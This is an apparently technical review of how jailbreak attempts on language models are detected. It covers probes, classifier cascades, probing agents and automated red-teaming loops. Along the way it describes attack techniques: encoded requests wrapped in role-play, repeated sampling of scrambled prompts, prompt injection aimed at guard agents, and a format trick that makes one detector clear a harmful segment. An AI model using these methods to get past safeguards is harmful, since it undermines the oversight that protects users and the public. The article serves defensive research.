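L = Σ *w_t* · BCE(*y*, σ(z̄_*t*))

*w_t* = exp(z̄_*t* / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_*s* / τ)

BCE is the same penalty as in the 2025 classifiers. The weights *w_t* add up to 1 over the exchange, and the setting τ, which the researchers left at 1, controls how much more weight high scores get. Suppose the shared paragraph has an average score of −4 and the toxin instructions have an average score of 3. A token in the instructions then has about 1,100 times the weight of one in the paragraph, so the probe can score the paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty.

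In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on any passage that the probe wrongly scores as dangerous, so training heavily penalizes confident false alarms. This suits the way the probe is used, because one score over the threshold is enough to interrupt a reply. Training for the 2025 classifiers addressed the same problem by gradually shifting to the highest score so far, but the new loss worked better when the researchers tried both on probes. Leaving out either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse.

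The comparison between the probe and separate classifiers used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. At a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It beat the smaller of the two classifiers from the cascade and nearly matched the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

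Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either one alone or averaging the two separate classifiers. This is apparently because the probe makes different mistakes from the classifiers. The two separate classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts more similarly than the probe and the Haiku classifier did. These results probably overstate performance a little, because the researchers tuned the mixture on the test data and tested it on recorded exchanges, where attackers could not react to the probe.

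### Four versions of Anthropic's safeguards

The final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe as its first stage. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system also runs the Haiku classifier and combines the two scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier

Here the system can block an exchange that the second-stage classifier would have cleared by itself, if the first-stage probe's score is high enough.

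Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got a system to answer more than five of the eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Costs are relative to the oldest system.

| System | High-risk flaws | Red-team queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Refusals in live traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
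| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. The final system uses about an eighth as much as the two-stage cascade and less than a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. In a month-long trial from December 2025, its probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which accounts for almost all of the system's compute. The final system refuses slightly more often than either alternative, about 500 times per million requests compared with 360 for the cascade.

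The differences in security are less certain because the counts are small. One flaw in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than any rate in the table. Combined, the three newer systems had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the oldest one. This is moderate evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps, but it isn't enough to rank the three newer systems.

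The systems also guarded different Claude models. For the last two tests, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made the attackers more effective, which counts in favour of the later systems.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. They found its one high-risk flaw after 30 hours, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The two-stage version gives reason for caution about these results. Participants in the reward programme sent it 569,000 queries without finding a method that got it to answer every question in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside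 the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Sending only the uncertain cases onward

Anthropic's cascades escalate everything above a single threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use two thresholds. Their probe reads the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and gives each prompt a score *s*:

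- If *s* ≤ τ₁, the system clears the prompt.
- If τ₁ < *s* < τ₂, it asks a language model to decide.
- If *s* ≥ τ₂, it flags the prompt.

The language model reviews only the uncertain exchanges, those the probe scores between two thresholds. This saves money when attacks are obvious, but the probe's confident mistakes go uncorrected, including both missed attacks and false alarms that a second stage might have corrected. The developer controls how much to spend by moving the thresholds apart or together.

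The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell from legitimate security work. They are also hard to detect in long prompts, where a request can be buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt will dilute the signal until it disappears. A simple linear probe of this kind missed 99.1% of the attacks in long prompts.

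Kramár and colleagues trained a probe only on short prompts, yet it missed just 3.0% of the attacks in long ones. It did this largely by averaging token scores over windows of ten tokens, with learned weights that favour the more informative tokens, and taking the highest average. A probe trained directly on long prompts also did well, but training it took 22 times the resources.

The table compares the improved probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the same prompts and an instruction to classify them.

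| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Plain attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreak techniques missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

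The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash and does better on several kinds of prompt. Flash is much better at detecting attacks that develop over several turns and attacks that another model has embedded in a narrative. Because their weaknesses are so different, combining them could improve detection.

The researchers ranked the systems by combining all these errors into one weighted figure, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash scored 2.04% and the probe 2.64%. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either, but sending more prompts than that made the results worse. A cascade could beat Flash even at about a fiftieth of its cost. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash as the second stage at every level of spending.

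The margins of error are wide and overlap for many of the settings compared. The cost advantage is far too large to be due to chance, but the claim that the cascade is more accurate than Flash alone needs a larger test. Google DeepMind has used these findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't do much to stop attackers who adapt, and the last row of the table shows how much a simple rewrite can achieve.

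### When the stronger detector does better alone

A cascade can also perform worse than its second stage alone. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CT0*, describes a security model with about 4 billion parameters that can make a decision in two ways. Its fast mode reads a request and returns a probability without writing anything, while its slow mode writes out an answer. The company behind it, Alias Robotics, was testing its own product, but the results are not all favourable.

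The test used 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones from WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised requests.

| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share sent to slow mode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast mode, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Fast mode, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% | 0% |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% | about 34% |
| Slow mode alone | 96.6% | 14.3% | 100% |

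The cascade avoided about two thirds of the slow answers, but the slow mode alone caught more attempts at practically the same false-positive rate. The two rates differed by half a percentage point, which is a single request.

The position of the uncertain band seems to explain much of this. The cascade sent requests scoring from 0.3 to 0.7 to the slow mode. Outside that band, it flagged everything scoring 0.2 or higher and cleared the rest. The published rates imply that the slow mode examined roughly 750 requests and cleared only about 25, of which 22 were real attempts. Some 90 other attempts scored below 0.2 and were cleared without a second check. About 20 of the 31 false alarms were requests scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, which the cascade flagged outright. A lower band would have given the slow mode more useful cases.

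On another task, reviewing program code for security faults, the fast mode reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and on sound code) of 84.1%, the slow mode 88.8% and the cascade 90.2%. In a test of recognizing whether a model had refused a request, the fast mode was right 96.5% of the time and the slow mode 76.7%. The cascade sent uncertain cases to the less accurate slow mode and was right only 82.3% of the time. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that a cascade improves accuracy when the two modes fail on different cases, but not when one is simply better. The results for Anthropic's probe and for Gemini fit this explanation.

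Thresholds also need to be set again for each kind of traffic. In a small test with prompt injections, a randomly chosen attack had a 99.8% chance of scoring higher in the fast mode than a randomly chosen harmless case. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, chosen in advance, the fast mode caught only 21 of 165 attacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised this to 88. Neither threshold produced a false alarm among the 70 harmless cases.

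### OpenAI's real-time monitors

Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2025 systems used a fast classifier to check whether a conversation was about a dangerous field such as biology, and ran a second classifier, which needed more compute, only if it was. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A topic is easier to recognize than a bad intention, and an attacker can't hide the topic of a question about viruses by inventing a respectable reason for asking it. However, every honest virologist's question also goes to the second stage, so the compute required depends on how much of the traffic concerns the field.

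OpenAI has since added detectors that read the model's activations. They first appeared in July 2026 with Sol and Terra, the two larger models described in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes how these detectors are now combined with the older design.

In the first tier, several topic classifiers screen every conversation, some for biology and chemistry and the rest for cybersecurity. Some of these classifiers read activations, and others are updated versions of the classifiers from earlier releases. If any classifier flags the content, it goes to the second tier. Requiring only one flag makes the first tier harder to evade but also sends more harmless traffic to the second tier.

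The second tier is a "safety reasoner", a specially trained language model that decides which kind of threat on a list, if any, the reply belongs to. It blocks high-risk replies, and its limits are stricter than those in the safety training of the model that wrote the reply. For example, it can block help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or with large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities. Researchers whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked can apply for looser limits.

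For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to monitor the model while it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply, and a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. This addresses a weakness of the 2025 Anthropic classifiers, which could stop a reply but couldn't take back what the user had already read. It also makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user waits only a moment for the rest of the answer. OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for every model because activation patterns differ between models.

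OpenAI tests the monitors on deliberately difficult material: borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators want caught, and synthetic examples of rarer behaviour. It reports that the reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards active on a set of biology requests. The guarded model refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates combine the monitors' blocks with the model's own refusals, including evasive replies, so the recall of the monitors alone may be quite different. Astra also wrongly refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with about 1% for Sol.

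OpenAI had accepted a similar trade-off with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. To limit the inconvenience, OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex send a blocked prompt to a less capable model.

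## Agents that test a suspicious prompt before it is judged

The screening detectors described so far read a text and return a score, while a probing agent can test a prompt before deciding. It can decode a string, cut a long document into pieces, look up earlier attacks, or send the model an altered copy of the prompt and see whether the reply changes. Each step takes at least one more call to a model. The agents in this section examine prompts that someone else wrote and do not search for new bypasses.

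### One prompt from flag to verdict

Suppose a service forbids pancake recipes, which stand in here for something dangerous. A user pastes in ten pages of a museum brochure with a string of apparently random letters in the middle. The last line of the prompt asks the model to play a ship's cook who decodes the string and follows the decoded instructions. The screening detector scores the prompt slightly above its threshold and escalates it.

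The agent decodes the string and finds a request for the quantities and steps for pancake batter. It then splits the prompt into segments and checks each one. The brochure is harmless, the decoded string contains a forbidden request, and the last line is an instruction to the model to act on it. From these findings, the agent restates the whole prompt in one sentence, "The user wants a pancake recipe." A search of stored attacks finds several that also combine a fictional role with encoded text.

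Finally, the agent sends the target model the plain restatement and the original prompt, and withholds both replies from the user. The model refuses the restatement but answers the original. Both ask for the same thing, so the model probably answered the original because of its disguise. The agent blocks the prompt and records the decoded text and its reasons for a human reviewer. If the string had contained the museum's opening hours, the agent would have cleared the prompt.

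The systems that researchers have tested each use only some of these steps.

### Altering the prompt and comparing the replies

In some attacks, a program optimizes a string of meaningless characters to make the model comply with the request it is added to. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that changing 10% of the characters in such a string can reduce the attack success rate to below 1%.

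*SmoothLLM* (2023) uses this fragility as a defence. It makes *N* copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and gets a reply to every copy. It then takes a vote:

V = 1 if (1/*N*) · Σ JB(*R_j*) > γ, and 0 otherwise

*R_j* is the reply to copy *j*, JB is 1 if a judge rates that reply as a jailbreak, and γ is the threshold. The user gets one of the replies that agree with the vote. With ten copies and a threshold of one half, the user would see a refusal if two replies were harmful and eight were refusals. If most of the replies were harmful, the user would get a harmful one.

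Attacks written in ordinary language survive a few typing errors much better. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) notes that changing characters gives only moderate protection against these attacks and worsens replies to ordinary prompts. It instead proposes changes that keep the prompt's meaning.

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the replies with each other instead of taking a vote, and flags a prompt if small changes to it make the replies differ widely. In tests with attacks that had worked on GPT-3.5, its accuracy on text was 86.14%. Accuracy on harmless prompts was only somewhat above 80%, so it may have flagged nearly a fifth of them. Its settings have to be tuned for each model. An attack that works every time could escape detection because the replies would be consistent.

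*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested SmoothLLM on a newer model, Qwen2.5-72B. Almost no attacks succeeded, but the system refused 96.4% of harmless prompts and added 13 times the model's normal response time. The high refusal rate may be due more to the test setup than to SmoothLLM. In the same tests, Llama Guard 3 refused 81% of harmless prompts, far more than other studies have found for guard models of that family.

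### Restating the request

Yin and colleagues' own defence checks whether a prompt can be rebuilt from a structured list of its parts. One model call writes the list, a second rebuilds the prompt from the list alone, and a third compares the result with the original. If a disguise kept part of the request out of the list, the rebuilt prompt will lack that part too, and the system treats the mismatch as a sign of deception. The second call can't restore the missing part, because different prompts can produce the same list and it has no way to distinguish them.

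Many attacks don't disguise their harmful intent, so a separate call checks the original prompt for it. The system blocks the prompt if it fails either check. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen2.5-72B, and its last row gives the share of harmless prompts refused.

| | No defence | Restating only | Direct reading only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests hidden in program code | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
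| Fluent prompts refined by another model | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Role-play prompts written by people | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

Restating works very well on requests scattered through program code. It hardly helps with role-play, where the request is in plain view and the attack relies on the surrounding story. Even with both checks, a quarter of the role-play prompts succeeded.

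These were recorded prompts. When Yin and colleagues let three automated attackers revise their prompts against the complete defence, the attackers succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful goals.

A simpler approach is to ask another model what the user is trying to achieve. Yin and colleagues tested two versions of such a defence, SelfDefend. On average, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time against the version that looks for harmful content and 8.7% of the time against the version that analyses intent. Most of the difference came from one attack, which finds its wording by random search. It succeeded 47% of the time against the first version and 4% against the second.

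### Decoding and splitting long inputs

*Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* describes RLM-JB, which the security company Silverfort built to find harmful instructions buried in long inputs. If the text looks like Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits, the program first decodes it. It leaves texts under 200 characters whole and splits longer ones by paragraph or into blocks of about 1,200 characters. A model then examines each segment separately and returns a verdict, a confidence score, the type of attack and an explanation.

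If any segment is malicious, the whole input counts as malicious. Fixed rules can then change the result. For example, the program flags text that is still unreadable after decoding.

The paper also describes linking fragments that look harmless on their own, but its formal account contains only the rule about single segments and a few checks on the full text. The program might therefore miss a request whose parts all look harmless.

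In a test with 400 attacks and 200 harmless prompts, RLM-JB with GPT-5.2 detected 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless prompts. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 92.5% and 0%. GPT-5.2 reading each prompt once caught 59.57% of the attacks, according to the paper, but Silverfort's own summary, *RLM-JB*, gives 53.5%. The lower figure is probably right, because the paper also reports a precision of 100% and an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 69.71%, which together imply a recall of 53.5%.

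Splitting the prompt may not explain the large gain, because the single-pass version had to answer with one word, while RLM-JB produced an explanation for each segment and also decoded the text. A fairer baseline would have let GPT-5.2 reason about the whole decoded prompt. A language model wrote the harmless prompts, and Silverfort expects more false alarms on real traffic.

### Asking the same question several times

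Language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, and attackers can exploit this. In a repeated-sampling attack, a program varies a harmful request by scrambling letters, changing capitals and adding noise, then submits thousands of versions until one works. With 10,000 versions per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

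Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, used repetition for defence. Their agent, DATDP, asks a model to reason about whether a prompt is dangerous or might be a jailbreak attempt, and to end with yes or no. It repeats the question *N* times, adding 2 points for each yes and subtracting 1 for each no. A positive total blocks the prompt. If *y* is the number of yes answers, the condition is

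2*y* − (*N* − *y*) > 0, or *y* > *N*/3

Slightly over a third of the answers is therefore enough to block a prompt. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times and the much smaller Llama 3 8B 25 times, though about 12 would have been enough for Llama.

| Prompts | Number | Blocked with Claude | Blocked with Llama |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain harmful requests | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Published versions that had worked on leading models | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
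| New versions that had worked on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| New versions that had failed on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| New versions chosen at random | 1,590 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

Most of the misses were requests for hateful or one-sided writing, such as an article claiming that postal ballots had led to voter fraud.

As the evaluator, Llama 3 8B blocked 99.8% of the prompt versions it had answered when it received them as ordinary prompts. This suggests the model could recognize the danger but did not act on it while its task was to be helpful. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a successful prompt has to be clear enough for one model to answer but obscure enough for the evaluator to miss the danger, which is difficult when both models understand text equally well.

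They estimate that the agent makes this attack about 500 times harder, but the attacker can automate the extra work. In their trial, 26,946 of 795,000 versions worked on Llama 3 8B. If the agent missed 0.2% of those, about 54 would still get through. The test included no harmless prompts with scrambled spelling. The agent has instructions to flag anything that might be a trick, so it could easily block those as well.

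Checking the replies instead of the prompts caught only 760 of 1,000 successful attacks. But it caught the three that one or other of the prompt evaluators had missed, so an operator could gain a little from checking both.

### Looking up similar attacks: GuardrailAgent

People reuse attacks that work, so an agent can compare a new prompt with old ones. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two agents and three reference collections: about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on attacks, and about 900 replies from jailbroken models.

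The input agent finds the three stored prompts most similar to the new one and flags it if the match is close. Otherwise, it checks the prompt against the summaries, which describe strategies in general terms and so can help with unfamiliar wording. If the prompt passes, the target model answers, and the output agent compares the reply with stored replies. When the output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection. The system also searches the web for new prompts and papers. Both agents run on GPT-4.1-mini.

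Chang and colleagues attacked ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo with ten kinds of jailbreak attempt and compared the system with Prompt Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 4. An attempt counts as detected under "Overall" if the system flags either the prompt or the reply.

| Detector | ChatGLM3: input | ChatGLM3: overall | Vicuna: input | Vicuna: overall | GPT-3.5: input | GPT-3.5: overall | False positives |
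|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard | 53.5% | – | 59.4% | – | 52.9% | – | 0.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 39.5% | 39.6% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 33.2% | 33.2% | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.6% | 72.0% | 68.3% | 73.1% | 69.4% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| GuardrailAgent | 93.1% | 93.9% | 90.9% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 1.6% |

One of the Llama Guard figures for GPT-3.5 must be wrong, because the overall rate can't be lower than the input rate.

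GuardrailAgent's lead is large, but the test suited it. Its summaries cover several of the attack methods in the test, and its stored prompts come partly from a collection that also contains two of the role-play templates. It caught every prompt based on those templates, but only 70% to 77% of prompts from PAIR, depending on the target. PAIR, like TAP, uses a second model to rewrite the request. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered overall detection on ChatGLM3 from 93.9% to 87.8%.

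The researchers tested the system on unfamiliar attacks by starting it with empty collections and letting it learn only from its own output agent. Input detection rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. The system needed only a few examples to detect attacks built on a fixed template, but PAIR and TAP attacks remained difficult to detect because their wording varies so much.

The false-positive rate of 1.6% comes from 1,000 harmless prompts that ChatGPT wrote, and only about a tenth of them involved role-play. Both false alarms printed in the paper involved role-play, so the rate for harmless role-play may be much higher. In one, a guide in Rome needed a one-day itinerary, and the system matched the prompt with a stored "jailbreak" that was itself a request for travel planning. Cleaning up the collection of stored jailbreaks would probably remove some of these errors.

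The researchers tested the output check separately on attacks that had drawn harmful replies from ChatGLM3. The input agent missed 13.7% of these, and the output agent caught 15.9% of the ones it missed. This added only about two percentage points, for an overall detection rate of 88.5%. The output agent's low catch rate also limits the feedback loop, since the system can't learn from attacks that neither agent detects. AutoDefense, an older multi-agent system that reads only replies, caught 47.3% of all the successful attacks in this test.

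Chang and colleagues chose these three target models, all several generations old, because the models' own protection is weak. The input agent doesn't depend on which model will answer, so it should recognize the same prompts when screening for a current model. However, a current model would refuse many of those prompts itself, the attacks that do work on it may look different from those in the collections, and its replies would differ too. The 94% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how many successful jailbreaks the system would prevent on a current model.

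### When to look more closely

GuardrailAgent examines every prompt it receives. In *Spider-Sense*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid routine checks in agents that use tools, where the overhead of checking every step grows quickly. They instruct the working agent to watch for risk in the user's request, its own plan, each action and each tool result. If something seems suspicious, the agent pauses and submits it for inspection.

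The inspection compares the item with a bank of known attacks for that stage. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, *v*, that represents its meaning, and calculates the highest similarity to any stored attack:

*s* = max cos(*v*, *v_i*)

If *s* is above a threshold, the inspection immediately reports a known attack. If *s* is below the threshold, a language model reasons about the item using the most similar cases. The working agent then decides whether to continue, stop or clean up the text.

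Low similarity doesn't clear an item, which is sensible because a new kind of attack may resemble nothing in the bank. The shortcut for close matches is riskier, as the itinerary for Rome shows. A close match might be better treated as one more reason for suspicion.

On the researchers' own test, which includes real tool calls, Spider-Sense cut the attack success rate from 45.5% to 13.6% for an agent based on Qwen-max and raised the average task time from 21.6 to 23.4 seconds. For an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate fell from 35.2% to 9.5%, but tasks took 37% longer on average. With two other defences, which check every step, tasks took three to nearly five times as long as with no defence. Spider-Sense wrongly stopped 10.4% of the harmless cases with Qwen-max and 19.1% with Claude, though the researchers had designed these cases to look like attacks.

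The method depends on the working agent noticing that something is wrong. When the researchers removed its instruction to watch for risky actions, the attack success rate rose by 29.9 percentage points. Separate screening would provide some protection when the agent misses an attack, because it doesn't depend on the agent becoming suspicious.

### When more agents do worse

In *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wit and Pang (2025) used AutoDefense to test whether several agents examine a reply better than one. In the one-agent version, GPT-3.5 reads a reply and decides whether it is acceptable. The two-agent version has an analyst and a judge. The three-agent version has one agent to assess the intention behind the reply, another to infer the original prompt, and a judge. In the two larger versions, a coordinator passes messages between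 the agents.

They used three attack templates on GPT-3.5 and collected 390 replies for each. GPT-4.1 provided the reference verdicts.

| Attack template | Agents | Harmful replies let through | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BetterDAN | 1 | 5 of 116 | 200 of 274 |
| | 2 | 29 of 116 | 26 of 274 |
| | 3 | 31 of 116 | 3 of 274 |
| JB | 1 | 6 of 215 | 110 of 175 |
| | 2 | 82 of 215 | 40 of 175 |
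| | 3 | 139 of 215 | 19 of 175 |
| Original AutoDefense attack | 1 | 5 of 190 | 27 of 200 |
| | 2 | 36 of 190 | 7 of 200 |
| | 3 | 41 of 190 | 2 of 200 |

With every template, using more agents let more harmful replies through and blocked fewer harmless ones. This was a reasonable trade-off for BetterDAN, since the single agent had blocked 73% of the harmless replies. For JB, the detection rate fell from 97% to 35%, and total errors rose from 116 to 158. The original attack also produced more errors with two or three agents than with one.

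The JB template makes a model answer twice, once normally and once as a fictional character. The normal answer is often a refusal, and the agents sometimes took this as evidence that the whole reply was safe. Wit and Pang suggest that dividing the work can keep the agents from considering the reply as a whole. Each arrangement also used different instructions, which may have made the larger teams more lenient. Some of the reference verdicts are doubtful too. For example, GPT-4.1 classified a list of programming languages commonly used for malware as harmful.

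The agents in this test were all GPT-3.5, so better models might work together more successfully. But the results show that adding agents can shift the balance between missed attacks and false alarms without improving accuracy.

### Questioning the user

When a prompt is ambiguous, an agent can ask what the user has in mind. Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, trained a small model to add follow-up questions to the main model's answer. The questions contain nothing usable but invite an attacker to reveal more. On recorded multi-turn attacks, the system defended successfully 98.05% of the time, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o alone. The data contained no harmless conversations, so a system that treated every user as an attacker would also have scored well.

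Users can also lie. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) studied the questioning of AI agents that conceal their aims on a social network. When the agents claimed to be harmless, a version of the method that asked a model for its judgement lost 11 to 13 percentage points of recall, because the model accepted this claim as true. Another version, which calculated how likely each answer would be if the agent had a particular aim, did better because genuine participants do not normally make sudden claims of innocence.

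### Delay, cost and hostile text

GuardrailAgent takes an average of 6.8 seconds to examine a prompt and another 3.6 seconds to examine the reply. Each prompt costs about $0.006 if the input agent blocks it and $0.009 if it goes on to the output agent. At the higher price, examining a million prompts would cost $9,000. If screening escalated only 5.5% of them, as the probe did in Anthropic's trial, the cost would be about $500.

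DoubtProbe reduces the wait by examining the prompt while the target model writes its reply, which the system holds back until the check is finished. This added 5% to the response time in a test with only ten different prompts. RLM-JB can take up to three times as long as a single pass, and Silverfort considers it better suited to monitoring sessions and ending dangerous ones than to checking each message before the model answers.

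An agent also has to read text written by an attacker, which may contain instructions for the agent. Chang and colleagues tested this by adding five kinds of injected instruction to their attack prompts. Markers around the prompt helped the agent distinguish it from its own instructions. The most effective kind of injection reduced input-side detection from 93.1% to 85.9%, roughly doubling the share of missed attacks. Chang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra text, which made the prompts less similar to stored attacks, and found no injection that reliably controlled the agent. Lower detection helps the attacker even without control of the agent, provided the target model still answers the longer prompt.

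In another test, a model replaced words with synonyms to try to stop a prompt from resembling any stored attack. This worked for 232 of 1,440 prompts, but only 48 of those also passed the input agent's check against the summaries, and only 20 succeeded on ChatGLM3. But the rewriting targeted only the similarity score. An attacker who could use the agent's final verdict to guide the rewriting would probably do better.

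Ordinary program code around the agent can also create vulnerabilities. If RLM-JB can't read a model's verdict on a segment because the format is wrong, it records the segment as safe. An attacker who gets the model to answer in the wrong format could therefore get a harmful segment cleared without persuading the model that it is harmless. Attackers could also exploit a rule that clears flagged text if it looks like news reporting and contains no signs of weapon instructions, because news reports are easy to imitate.

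## Agents that search for prompts that bypass safety training

A developer can also have probing agents write jailbreak attempts and send them to its own model, so that it can fix weaknesses before attackers use them. This automated red teaming usually starts before a release and continues afterwards, because models and attacks keep changing.

### Why a sample of prompts can't show that a model is safe

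Nobody can test every prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even the techniques that attackers already use produce far too many prompts to test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 such techniques for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and calculated that they combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks.

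Testers therefore work with samples. If a share *p* of all attacks works, the chance that *n* attacks picked at random all fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fraction *p* of the attacks in a pool work, the chance that *n* randomly chosen attacks all fail drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees 1,000 random attacks fail can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the attacks in the pool work. An attacker needs only one working attack, and a pool of 100 million could still contain nearly 300,000.

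Skilled attackers also find jailbreaks more often than random search does. When Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques on Grok 4.5, 63 (6%) were universal jailbreaks. An experienced red-teamer then put together 500 combinations of the same techniques, and 385 (77%) were universal. A search therefore has to concentrate on the prompts that a skilled attacker would try.

### Why training may always leave something to find

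In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf and colleagues proved, within a formal framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can draw it out, and that longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it completely therefore doesn't protect against someone who can choose the prompt.

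A simplified version of the argument treats the model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The badly behaved one has a tiny weight α. Suppose the attacker writes sentences that are *r* times as likely to come from the badly behaved generator. After *n* sentences, the odds that the model continues in its style are

odds = α/(1 − α) · *r*ⁿ

If α is one in a million and *r* is 2, then 20 sentences bring the odds to about even, and 30 bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in the attacker's favor. If further training cut α by a factor of a thousand, the attacker would need only ten more sentences to reach the same odds.

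This version assumes that the two generators write noticeably different text and that the model keeps adjusting to the evidence in the prompt. Real models may not work this way. The result also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. And it applies to the model alone, whereas a commercial service can add classifiers and limit the length of prompts. Wolf and colleagues regard the early ChatGPT jailbreaks, in which users got the model to play a malicious character, as a practical demonstration, but those jailbreaks fit the explanation based on competing objectives equally well.

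### The search loop

Most automated searches use three models. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacking model then revises its prompt based on the reply or the score, and the cycle repeats until the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source framework from Tencent that includes several versions of this loop. Crescendo, the attack that starts with innocent questions, follows one conversation. When the target refuses, Crescendo returns to an earlier point and tries a different continuation, up to a fixed number of times. TAP builds a tree of candidate prompts and expands the branches that the judge scores highest. Repeated sampling tries altered copies of a prompt and stops at the first one that the target doesn't refuse.

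Some attacks in the framework are simple text transformations, such as ciphers, which take almost no computation and give the same result every time. Others need a model to write each turn, so they take more computation and are harder to reproduce, but they can respond to the target's latest reply.

The framework also tests finished agents, such as customer-service bots, which the tester can reach only by talking to them. Every exchange costs money and counts towards the service's rate limit, so the testing agent first finds out what the bot can do. If the bot can't read documents, for example, the testing agent sends at most one light probe to check whether the bot obeys instructions hidden in one, then moves on.

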